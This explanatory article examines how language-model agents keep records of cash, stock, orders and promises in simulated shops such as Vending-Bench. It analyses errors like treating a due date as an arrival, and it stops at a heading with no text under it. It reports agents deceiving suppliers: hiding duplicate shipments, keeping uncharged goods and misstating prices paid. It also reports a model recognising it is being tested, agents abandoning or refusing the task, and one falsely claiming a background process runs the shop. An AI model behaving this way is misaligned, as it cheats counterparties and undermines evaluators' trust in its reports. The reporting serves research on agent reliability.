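# How autonomous agents track inventory, cash, orders and commitments when they run a business

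## What business state is and where an agent keeps it

An autonomous business agent is a program that uses a large language model to run a shop or similar business with little human help. It picks products, orders stock, sets prices, answers customers and pays bills. Most of what researchers know about such agents comes from simulated businesses, which range from the single vending machine in Vending-Bench to online stores with tens of thousands of products to choose from. Some comes from real shops. In all of them the agent has to track how much cash it has, what is on the shelf, what is on its way and what it has promised to whom, which is surprisingly hard to do over months of trading.

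An agent consists of a large language model (LLM) and a program that runs it. The model reads and writes text and retains nothing between calls. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", and Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026) includes working code for such a loop. The program keeps a list of messages and sends the whole list to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with text, which may include a request to use a tool, say to check the warehouse or place an order. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the list and calls the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool request or the program reaches its turn limit.

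*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives such an agent 20 simulated vending machines to run for 180 days. The agent has 18 tools, including one that ends the day. When the agent uses that tool, the simulator calculates sales and charges, then sends a new report the next morning.

### State, record and belief

Business state means the facts that a business's next decision depends on, namely its cash, stock, open orders, debts and promises at that moment. The true state is how things actually stand in the shop or simulator, whether or not anyone has recorded it. A record is any stored statement about the state, such as a database row or a line in the agent's notes. The agent's belief is what it takes the state to be when it acts, which can be inferred only from what it writes and does. Suppose there are 40 cans on the shelf, the database lists 60, and the agent promises a customer 50.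 The true state is 40, the record is 60, and the agent evidently believes there are at least 50.

Theorists describe this situation with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to language-model agents, which receive only partial observations of the environment's true state and so have to maintain a belief about it. In the simulated online store of *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), for example, the agent can look up its cash, its open orders and a supplier's current stock. But the simulator draws each order's outcome in advance, including whether the customer will cancel or demand a refund, and the agent learns the outcome only when it happens.

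In textbooks, a belief assigns a probability to every possible state s, given the history h of observations so far: b(s) = P(s | h). For example, a belief about a delivery of cans might be 80% that it has arrived and 20% that it is still on the road. An agent running a shop rarely calculates these probabilities. Instead, it writes that the cans have arrived, or starts selling them without writing anything.

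In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that saving more history doesn't help by itself, because history is evidence about past states and the agent still has to turn it into one consistent estimate of the present. Their method makes the model write out that estimate and then checks it, since a model's written belief can contradict itself (their example is a microwave listed as both open and closed) or contradict what the agent has just observed. The method came first overall on all four of their benchmarks, and it beat the strongest rival by up to 22.68% on a set of simulated household chores. These results support the general point, but they are weaker evidence about shops, where many quantities change while the agent is busy with something else.

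### Four places where state can sit

The context window is the text the model can read when it produces its next output. It contains the operator's instructions, the tools' replies and the model's own earlier words. Text stays there until the program runs short of room and deletes the oldest part (eviction) or replaces it with a summary (compaction). *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of up to four online stores, gives its agent a separate memory partly because "evicted text leaves nothing behind". Problems can start before eviction, since Anthropic reports that models recall facts less accurately as the window fills. The window also works as a log, so Monday's balance stays in it next to Thursday's, and nothing marks the older figure as out of date.

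Notes are text that the agent writes and saves outside the context window so it can read them back later. In AutoVend, the agent has one notebook of at most 6,000 characters, and every write replaces all of it. If the new text is too long, the tool rejects it and keeps the old notes, so an agent that overlooks the rejection will later read the old notes as if they were the new ones. Notes last until the agent changes them, but they can go out of date because sales and deliveries don't update them. In one MerchantBench run, Shi and colleagues found that on day 282 the agent misremembered day 285 as the end of the year. It stopped filling empty product slots with 83 days left and corrected itself only after day 285 had passed.

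Models can recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to act on the updated fact, according to *STALE* (2026), a test of 400 scenarios in which newer information implicitly overrides something in an assistant's memory. Those scenarios concern facts about a user, so the result applies to stock counts only by analogy. One remedy is to keep fast-changing facts out of the notes. Hermes, an agent framework used in the MerchantBench experiments, instructs the model not to save anything that will be stale within a week, which would rule out nearly every cash balance.

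Databases hold the entries that the business's software makes as things happen. The agent changes them only indirectly, by placing an order or setting a price through a tool, and they normally outlast any conversation. A business usually treats one database as its system of record for a given fact, meaning the authority when copies disagree. The bank account might be the authority for cash, and the warehouse system for stock. A database goes stale when something happens and nobody enters it, as when someone in a real shop drops a crate and doesn't record the loss. A simulator can avoid this problem because the same code can move the goods and update the database.

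Even an accurate database covers only what its designers chose to store. In the simulated wholesale business of *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), the agent sees events only through database records, and these don't include sales lost to shortages. Customers the agent has let down order less some weeks later. The agent can see the fall in orders but has to work out the cause itself. Only 21.4% of the quarters with customers who reacted this way contained any written link between the fall and the earlier shortages.

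A tool output is the text a program returns when the agent calls it. At best it is accurate at the moment of the call, and it can go out of date while it stays in the context window. It may also be incomplete. For example, AutoVend's paged queries return 20 rows by default, and its database query tool returns at most 500. Isabella He describes a setting that replaces old tool results with a short placeholder, by default once the context passes 100,000 tokens, and keeps the three most recent. The agent can then see that it checked the stock, but not what the result was. She considers this safe because the agent can call the tool again. A new call returns today's stock level, but it can return last Tuesday's only if the database keeps a history.

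The programmer Simon Willison's *Building effective agents* quotes Anthropic's advice that an agent should gain "ground truth" from its environment at each step, for instance from tool results. For a shop, that term slightly overstates how reliable a tool result is, because a stock query returns what the database holds, and the database may be wrong about what is on the shelf. Still, a fresh reply from the system of record is usually the best information the agent can get without sending someone to count the stock.

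### The arithmetic of a small shop

Simple identities tie the figures together:

- closing stock = opening stock + received − sold − written off
- closing cash = opening cash + receipts − payments
- inventory position = on hand + on order − promised

Written-off stock is stock that has expired, broken or gone missing. Receipts are money that has come in, which may happen after the sale. An agent should check the inventory position before reordering, because if it looks only at stock on hand, it will order again while the first delivery is still on its way.

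For example, a shop starts with $500 and no stock. It orders 60 cans at $1 each and pays at once. The cans arrive, the shop sells 20 at $2 each, and then a customer reserves another 10 but has not yet paid.

| Event | Cash | On hand | On order | Promised | Inventory position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order 60 cans at $1 | $440 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Cans arrive | $440 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
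| 20 sell at $2 | $480 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Customer reserves 10 | $480 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The identities give closing figures of 0 + 60 − 20 − 0 = 40 cans and 500 + 40 − 60 = $480. The reservation changes neither figure, but it leaves the shop only 30 cans free to sell. It is a commitment, a promise that binds future stock or cash, and it is the easiest line to lose track of because nothing physical happens.

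Net assets are cash plus the value of stock and money owed to the business, minus its debts. Most of these simulations use them in some form as the final score. With stock valued at cost, as in AutoVend, net assets stay at $500 until the first sale and are $520 after the 20 cans have sold. Buying the cans did not change net assets, though it would look like a $60 loss from the cash balance alone.

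### Five ways a line can be wrong

A record can be missing, stale, miscounted, counted twice or invented. Any line of the example can fail in any of these ways.

| Error | Order (cash $440, 60 on order) | Arrival (60 on hand) | Sale (cash $480, 40 on hand) | Reservation (30 free to sell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No entry: cash $500, nothing on order | No entry: 60 still on order | No entry: cash $440, 60 on hand | No entry: 40 free |
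| Stale | Balance of $500, read before the payment | Shelf count of 0, read before the van came | Note from delivery day: 60 on hand | Customer has since cancelled; note still holds back 10 |
| Miscounted | 60 entered as 66: cash $434 | Supplier sent 54; entry is 60 | Price entered as $1: cash $460 | 10 entered as 1: 39 free |
| Counted twice | Second entry: cash $380, 120 on order | 60 on hand and the same 60 still on order | Second entry: cash $520, 20 on hand | Second entry: 20 free |
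| Invented | The order never went out; cash is really $500 | Due date has passed, but no van came | A forecast of 20 sales, entered as fact | The customer only asked the price |

A missing entry and a stale one can leave the agent with the same wrong number, here $500 in cash. The agent can correct a stale figure by reading the balance again, but if nobody ever entered the payment, every new query will still return $500.

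Research on agents in general has found similar errors. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a catalogue of agent hallucinations, includes agents that repeat steps they have already completed and agents that assume a change that never happened. In a shop, the first error leads an agent to place the same order twice, and the second leads it to count a delivery that never came. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that believe a command succeeded when it failed, or that miss a real change on the screen. A more extreme case comes from *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated store. In four of nine attempts at a full year, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a background process was running the shop, and then waited. Those four attempts scored about 0.1 on average, compared with 0.799 for the five in which the model actually ran the store.

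The identities catch only a closing figure that does not follow from the listed events, for example because of an addition error or a total copied from an old note. They still hold if the whole sale of 20 cans is missing, since stock is then 0 + 60 = 60 and cash is 500 − 60 = $440. They also hold if a sale is recorded twice. Double-entry bookkeeping, which enters every transaction in two accounts, catches a half-recorded sale but not one that nobody entered. Luo and colleagues similarly distinguish beliefs that conflict with each other from beliefs that conflict with the evidence, and a missing sale leads to the second kind. Finding it requires reconciliation, which means comparing the record with a bank statement or a count of the shelf and explaining every difference.

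*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) observes that false beliefs can spread through an agent's later decisions even when each step of its reasoning is logically sound. In the framework of Lin and colleagues, the agent computes its plan from its belief and its goal, so a fault in either can spoil the plan.

Suppose the agent has lost track of the $60 it paid for the cans. It believes it has $540, but the account holds $480. A supplier offers a lot for $500 that the agent expects, correctly, to sell within days for $900. Buying would be the right decision if the shop had $540, but it is $20 short and the payment bounces. The agent made this mistake because it had the wrong balance. It already understood that its goal was to make a profit, so understanding the goal better would not have helped.

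Agents can also fail to act on information they already have. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* reports that in 107 of 136 audited cases across nine models, agents stocked less than 60% of what their own written forecasts called for. Tight cash may explain some of these shortfalls, but a more accurate stock count would not have made the agents follow their forecasts.

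## Orders in transit: how agents come to believe goods have arrived

An agent that records goods as received because their due date has come has made up a fact about its stock. Runs usually went wrong this way in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), the founding study of language models as shopkeepers. The models it tested are long out of date, but the paper prints enough of the agents' messages to follow the error from the first email to the collapse of the business.

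### A vending machine run by email

Each agent started with $500 and one vending machine, for which it paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find wholesalers through a search engine, order by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each task is easy, but Backlund and Petersson wanted to see whether a model could keep doing them all for months. They let each run last 2,000 messages unless the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row, and they ran each model five times. Most runs used around 25 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and took five to ten hours.

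At every step the model received the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It could also save notes in three places with no set size limit: a scratchpad for free text, a key-value store that files each fact under a name, and a vector database that finds saved text by similarity of meaning.

A sub-agent stood in for a person or robot on site. The main agent gave it instructions in ordinary language and could ask it what it had done. The sub-agent moved products from storage into the machine, collected cash, set prices and counted what the machine held.

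Goods could therefore be in storage, in the machine or in transit. One of the agent's tools listed what was in storage, and the sub-agent could report on the machine. The paper lists no tool for tracking goods in transit, so the agent had only its emails to go by. It placed orders by emailing a wholesaler the product names, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the wholesaler's replies, using real information about that company. The goods arrived a few days later, and the agent then learned by email that they were in storage.

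Time moved only when the agent called a tool. Each call advanced the clock by five minutes to five hours, except for one tool that skipped to the next morning, when the agent received a list of the products sold and any new email. The simulator calculated each product's sales from a reference price, a base sales figure and a price elasticity (how strongly demand reacts to price), then adjusted for the weekday, month and weather.

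The final score was net worth, including cash still in the machine and unsold goods at their wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task took the agent's role through a chat interface for five hours.

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Mean day sales stopped | Mean day window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
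| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

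Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the human participant on average, but sold nothing in its worst run. The human played only once, which is too few runs to judge how reliable people are at this, though the participant thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played.

Net worth doesn't reliably show which agents lost track of their business, because an agent that gives up loses only $2 a day and any goods it has bought still count at cost. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 even though four of its five runs failed within days without a sale. Its worst run also ended with a higher net worth than GPT-4o's worst run, although GPT-4o sold at least 108 units in every run. Units sold and the day sales stopped are better indicators.

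In the best Sonnet run, from early 2025, the agent already kept good records. It tracked the remaining units and average daily sales of each product, and it worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human never noticed. But it based its orders on what was in the machine. When the machine ran low, it bought new products instead of using the ones in storage, so its inventory position left out part of its stock on hand. Its storage filled up while its cash stayed below the $500 it had started with. This did not lower its score, because unsold goods counted at full cost.

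Sonnet also wrote a long daily summary to its scratchpad, covering sales, stock levels and how the day had gone, but never read the summaries back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped it reason. A simpler possibility is that Sonnet didn't need to retrieve them, because whatever a model writes to a scratchpad also passes through its context window, and yesterday's summary was probably still there. The human used the same scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which don't change from day to day.

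### From a due date to a false arrival

Backlund and Petersson describe a failure that ran along much the same lines in different models:

1. The agent places an order and receives a confirmation email with an expected arrival date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes that the goods are in storage.
3. It tells the sub-agent to fill the machine. The simulator may not deliver the goods until later in the day, so the sub-agent finds nothing and reports an error.
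4. The agent looks for an explanation. The right one is that the goods are still a few hours away, but the agent has already ruled that out.
5. It settles on some other explanation, such as a system failure or a dishonest supplier, and spends its time on that instead of checking the storage again.

In the earlier example, the agent has moved the 60 cans from "on order" to "on hand" half a day too soon. Its inventory position is 60 either way, so the check that stops an agent from ordering twice will not reveal the mistake. The first sign of trouble is the sub-agent's error message, which is good evidence that the cans have not arrived. The agent could find out whether the cans have arrived by checking storage again in the afternoon or waiting for the delivery email. Waiting until the next morning costs $2 and a day's sales.

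The confirmation email contained nothing false, but the agents treated the expected date, which was a forecast, as a report that the goods had arrived. To avoid this mistake, an agent has to keep the order open until the storage list or a delivery email shows that the goods are there, even if the expected date has passed.

The paper gives no count of the runs that failed this way. It describes the way models failed as "usually the same" and illustrates this with excerpts, presumably chosen in part because they are striking. The excerpts are good evidence of how the error unfolds, but not of what share of the lost money it caused.

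### What the agents did next

In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent believed that its orders had arrived and could not understand why restocking failed. It also misread the rules, thinking that the business would fail after ten days without a sale. The actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees, which it still had plenty of money to cover. When it thought it had one day left, it searched for a support team and wrote to an executive team, neither of which existed, and then announced that it was closing the business.

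The agent had closed the business only in its emails, so the simulator went on charging $2 a day. The agent took these charges for theft and reported them to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. One message listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack". The arithmetic is consistent, since $24 is twelve daily fees and the two figures add up to $500. But the agent was wrong about whether the business was open and, before that, about whether its goods had arrived.

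Whenever a model failed to use a tool, the program sent it the same one-sentence instruction to continue its mission. The instruction contained no information about stock or deliveries, so it gave the agent no reason to change its mind. From message 391 onwards, Sonnet answered with refusals, and at message 1,076, the last of the run, it sent an empty reply.

In another run, Sonnet's sales were poor because it had not understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed the machine's location. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and set up meetings with vendors about other locations.

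The worst run of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, began with the same mistaken belief that goods had arrived, and the agent looked for someone who could fix the problem. Later it stopped calling tools correctly. For about 1,300 messages, it wrote sentences such as "Advancing the simulation to the next day", which the program could not execute. Only tool calls advanced the simulation's clock, so delivery emails could no longer reach the agent. This formatting error was unrelated to the agent's records, but it left the agent unable to correct them.

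Gemini 1.5 Pro also failed to notice that its orders had not arrived. Late in one run it wrote that it was down to its "last few dollars" when it still had about half its starting money. Using the balance tool once would have corrected this. The agent seems to have inferred its cash from how badly it thought the business was going, though the short excerpt doesn't prove it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked the storage once, before its goods had come, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods then arrived, and the agent went on relying on the old count. It wrote to the supplier every day with shrinking deadlines, from 30 days' notice of legal action down to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50:

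- a refund of $272.50 for the goods
- $154 for daily fees
- $30,500 for the destruction of its business

The second item is correct for the 77 days the agent cites, at $2 a day. After 124 days, the agent put its losses at $54,520.50. It could have been selling the goods it was complaining about all this time. Each day without sales added to its claim and seemed to confirm it, and the agent dismissed the supplier's response as evasive.

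The two mistakes about deliveries need slightly different checks. Sonnet and o3-mini relied on a delivery date and needed to check the storage first. Haiku had checked the storage, but only once, and needed to check again. A rule such as "always verify before acting" would have helped Sonnet more than Haiku, which had verified but was working from an outdated result.

One run recovered after the agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, declared at message 245 that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it was begging the program for something to do. It then began to write a third-person story about itself, in which the agent reluctantly checked its inbox. At message 1,081 it noticed that an email it had seen before was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine, so the goods must have arrived after that attempt. It sent the sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

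This took more than 800 messages, although the agent only compared the dates of two events, using information it could have had earlier. Designers can have a program make the same comparison every time, for instance by showing the time of the last storage check next to the time of the latest delivery email.

### Were memory limits to blame?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits". Limited memory could do harm because an agent recalls less well from a long context window or because older text is dropped from it, and their evidence bears differently on each possibility.

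They first varied the size of the window, giving GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse, and all three groups used their note-taking tools about equally often. If lost history had been the main problem, a larger window should have helped. But the test covered only one small model, with five runs per setting, and the results varied widely. At the standard size, net worth rose in only two of the five runs, so one unusually good or bad run could change the average substantially.

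Their other test compared the last two columns of the table above. If full windows caused the failures, models whose windows filled later should also have kept selling for longer. The Pearson correlation between the two columns was 0.167, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation.

Nine averages can't support much of a conclusion. With so few points, the usual 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.167 runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, which includes a strong relation in either direction. Leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to 0.81. That model's mean and worst run are identical, at $273.70 and 118 units. Five separate runs would be very unlikely to produce this match, so the model's row probably comes from a single run.

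A correlation of 0.81 would not show that memory was the cause either. A model that writes little each day takes more days to fill its window. It also gets through more simulated days before it reaches 2,000 messages, so it has more time to sell. That alone could make both columns rise together.

The timing does not settle whether lost history caused sales to stop. In seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the window had filled, 51 days after in Sonnet's case. The paper takes this as evidence that long input was not the sole cause, since the input had already stopped growing. That is a fair argument, and it is stronger because the models could accept at least 100,000 tokens and were given only 30,000. But history is dropped only once the window is full, so if its loss were the cause, sales would also be expected to stop some time after that.

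The traces support the authors' conclusion better than the statistics do. An agent that misreads a delivery date is working from an email only a few days old, which it can reread at any time. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8 on average, more than three weeks before its context window filled. So it seems an agent can wrongly believe goods have arrived without having forgotten anything. But all the main models used their tools much less after about 120 days, and lost history may have contributed to that slow decline.

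Some of the inactivity probably had nothing to do with records. GPT-4o mini sold no more when the daily fee was removed. It seemed to get stuck in loops, waiting for the next day instead of working towards a sale.

### Deliveries that may never come

Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has since replaced it with *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it has a full year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance. Unsold goods no longer count, so an agent can't make up for a poor year with a large stock, as the best Sonnet run could. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a second-hand summary, the agent's context window holds 69,000 tokens and the program trims it automatically.

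The instructions state that orders "will be automatically registered in your storage inventory when they arrive", so an agent that reads them carefully knows to rely on the storage inventory to tell whether a delivery has arrived. But deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing a deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, also lists deliveries that fail altogether.

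This makes the problem harder than it was in the original test. In 2025, an agent that found the storeroom empty could simply wait, but in the new version waiting is right at first and wrong later. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 orders arrive on the due date, 15 arrive up to a week late, and 5 never arrive because the supplier has closed. An empty storeroom on the morning of the due date is no cause for alarm, because the probability that the order is lost is only 5%. By the next morning, 20 of the 100 orders are still missing and 5 of those are lost, so the probability that a missing order is lost has risen to 25%, and after a week it is 100%.

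As an order becomes more overdue, the sensible response changes from checking again, to asking the supplier, to buying elsewhere. An agent that records the goods as received on the due date takes none of these steps, because it no longer has an open order to follow up.

An agent's records can also be wrong from the moment it places an order. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* (2026) quotes Andon Labs on a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. If the agent counted those goods as on order, it was expecting a delivery that would never come. Andon Labs attributed this to too much trust in suppliers. That is a fault of judgement, but it would damage the stock record just as misreading an email would.

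### Current scores and current errors

Models have become much better at the task overall. Futurism reported that the leading model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged just over $8,000. By November the best average had doubled, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short Chinese news item reporting Andon Labs' results. Several of the September figures below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table shows only a selection of results, and each average is based on five or six runs where Andon Labs states the number.

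| Model | Mean bank balance after a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 新智元, November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | Andon Labs, September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | Andon Labs, September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 新智元, November |
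| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Andon Labs, September |

The gap between the top two models is smaller than the margin of error on Astra's score, so a few more runs could easily change their order. These figures aren't comparable with the $2,218 from 2025 because the run length and scoring method are different. Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, which would put the best model at roughly a quarter of what is possible. That estimate isn't the result of a person's run.

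A year-end balance does not show how often an agent misread a delivery, but there is indirect evidence that the error is less destructive than it was. Andon Labs says the top models use tools at a steady rate through the whole year, whereas in 2025 every main model slowed down and some stopped for good. An agent that mistakes a due date for an arrival loses very little if it checks again the next day, so the steady activity could come from agents that never make the mistake or from agents that make it often and recover.

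Some of the dishonest behaviour that Andon Labs describes also suggests that newer models compare what they ordered with what came. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for. An agent has to notice an extra delivery before it can decide to hide it, so in these cases the stock record was apparently accurate and the fault lay in what the agent did with it. But these examples were chosen to illustrate deception, and we can't tell from them how many deliveries the same models missed.

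Prices are a clearer example of records that agents still get wrong. "Models misremember prices all the time", Andon Labs writes, so it calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, paid $1.35 for a soda and 13 steps later told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The same test would be useful for deliveries. An agent that acts as if it has cans in stock has overlooked evidence if the storage list in its context window shows none. If the window contains only an expected delivery date, the agent has assumed that the cans arrived as expected.

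Newer models may also know the test too well. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it was in Vending-Bench and recalled from the paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base sales figure. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, and it wondered whether the companies it traded with were real. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include suppliers that fail and cheat. But even a staged bankruptcy stops the delivery, so the agent still needs other goods.

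Fable 5.2 came twelfth. It placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices, paid 40% more for the same goods and had trouble remembering things. Andon Labs said its caution explained only part of the poor result. The paper it had evidently read also describes the arrival error and how to avoid it. A model that waits for the delivery email in Vending-Bench 2 may therefore be remembering the answer from the paper, and might not be as careful in a shop whose deliveries work differently.

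## Working out balances from a transcript

An agent in Vending-Bench can look up its cash with one tool call. If a business has no such tool, or the agent doesn't use it, the agent has to work out the balance from the text in its context window. Suppose that text contains these six items, with plenty of unrelated messages in between:

| Item in the transcript | Change in cash | Balance |
|---|---|---|
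| Opening balance | – | $500 |
| The agent pays a supplier for cans | −$60 | $440 |
| The supplier thanks the agent for the $60 | none | $440 |
| Sales report: 20 cans at $2 | +$40 | $480 |
| Another supplier quotes $35 for crisps | none | $480 |
| The agent refunds a customer for two cans | −$4 | $476 |

To get $476, the agent has to find the four lines that change the balance and add or subtract each one correctly, once. It also has to recognise that the thank-you message refers to a payment it has already counted, and that nobody has bought the crisps. Even if its arithmetic is correct, it will get $416 if it treats the thank-you as a second payment, or $480 if it overlooks the refund.

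*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested parts of this job separately. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to add each new number to a running total, and declined faster when they also had to look up each number first. The main difficulty seems to be keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

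### Why a balance is harder to follow than a price

Researchers call the general ability entity tracking or state tracking. An early test was Kim and Schuster's boxes task from 2023, which *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes and reuses. The model reads what is in each of seven boxes, reads 1 to 12 operations that change the contents, and then states what each box holds. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), models showed real but limited ability on this task, and training on code improved it. The task may understate what models can do. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) used natural stories instead, and models with fewer than a billion parameters did better than people, who were far from perfect.

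A balance is harder to follow than many of the facts in a story because each transaction changes it by some amount, so a reader needs every transaction since the last known balance. When a shop changes a price, a reader needs only the latest one.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) measures this difference with a benchmark called StateBench. It counts the steps at which changing a value could alter the final answer. The median share of such steps is 8% in problems where new values only replace old ones, and 76% in problems where values also increase by a given amount.

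Current models do well on the replacement problems. On the increment problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all fell to chance level once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Judging by the benchmark's usual number of tokens per update, that is several hundred to a few thousand updates, which a busy shop could reach within weeks. The numbers in StateBench wrap around at a maximum, as on a clock, and a problem can have up to 16 variables, so a model might lose track of a single bank balance at a different point. Smaller open models did much worse when the benchmark phrased the same updates as instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells.

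### What a fixed number of layers can do

Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, but it can build only on the results of earlier layers. If the model applied one transaction per layer, it would run out of layers long before the end of a year's transactions.

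A model can work out a balance in fewer sequential steps by combining neighbouring transactions. A payment of $60 and sales of $40 make a net change of −$20, which the model can then combine with the net change from the next pair. Eight transactions take three rounds of pairing, and 1,000 take ten.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found something similar in trained models. They trained models to report the order of a set of objects after a series of shuffles, then examined and altered the models' internal activity. Some models combined neighbouring shuffles in ever larger groups. Others first used a shortcut, working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, and then combined groups to find the rest of the answer. These models were sometimes less reliable on long sequences. The study found no evidence that the models went through the shuffles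 one at a time.

Even with pairing, the number of rounds grows with the length of the history, while the number of layers stays the same. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) states that transformers with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot solve the hardest state-tracking problems at every length. One such problem is the shell game, in which cups keep swapping places. The proof depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely believed but unproven conjecture. Roughly, this means that some problems can be solved by circuits that gain a few layers as the input grows, but not by circuits of fixed depth. Widening the layers instead is impractical, since *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that the width would have to grow enormously with the length of the text.

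Working out a bank balance is easier than these hardest problems. Sinha and colleagues point out that adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so a fixed-depth transformer could do it in theory. In practice, models that had to answer without writing any steps could not add more than about six numbers in one turn. These included DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were among the largest open models of 2025. Keeping track of a shop is more like the shell game when the order of events matters, for example when staff keep swapping the contents of storage bins.

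The limit applies when a model writes nothing down. Once it has written "balance: $440", it can read that figure back and apply only the next transaction. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show that writing out steps helps considerably if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, but not much if it grows only with the logarithm of that length. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any computer program, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

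The theory therefore doesn't rule out an agent keeping a correct balance for years if it writes subtotals or runs code, but it doesn't show that a particular agent will do so without slips. Writing every subtotal also uses up the context window, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model applies each update correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent of each other. The probability that n updates in a row are all correct is then pⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of updates the model can get through with a chosen success rate s:

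n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.999 and s = 0.5, this is about 693 updates.

| Accuracy per update (p) | 100 updates all correct | 1,000 updates all correct | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 updates |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 updates |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | about 6,930 updates |

When p is close to 1, the 50% point is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step reaches it after about ten times as many steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can matter a lot on long tasks. An agent that tracked its own cash through a year of Vending-Bench 2, for example, would have to subtract the daily fee 365 times. At p = 0.999, it would get all of those subtractions right only 69% of the time, not counting any errors in recording sales or orders.

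The formula treats a balance that is one cent off as a failure, though an error that small would rarely change a decision. It also assumes that nobody corrects errors. If the agent reads its true balance from the bank after every 30 updates, only errors since the last reading matter. Just before the next reading, its figure is right with probability 0.999³⁰, or 97%, no matter how long the shop has been open.

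### When one error leads to another

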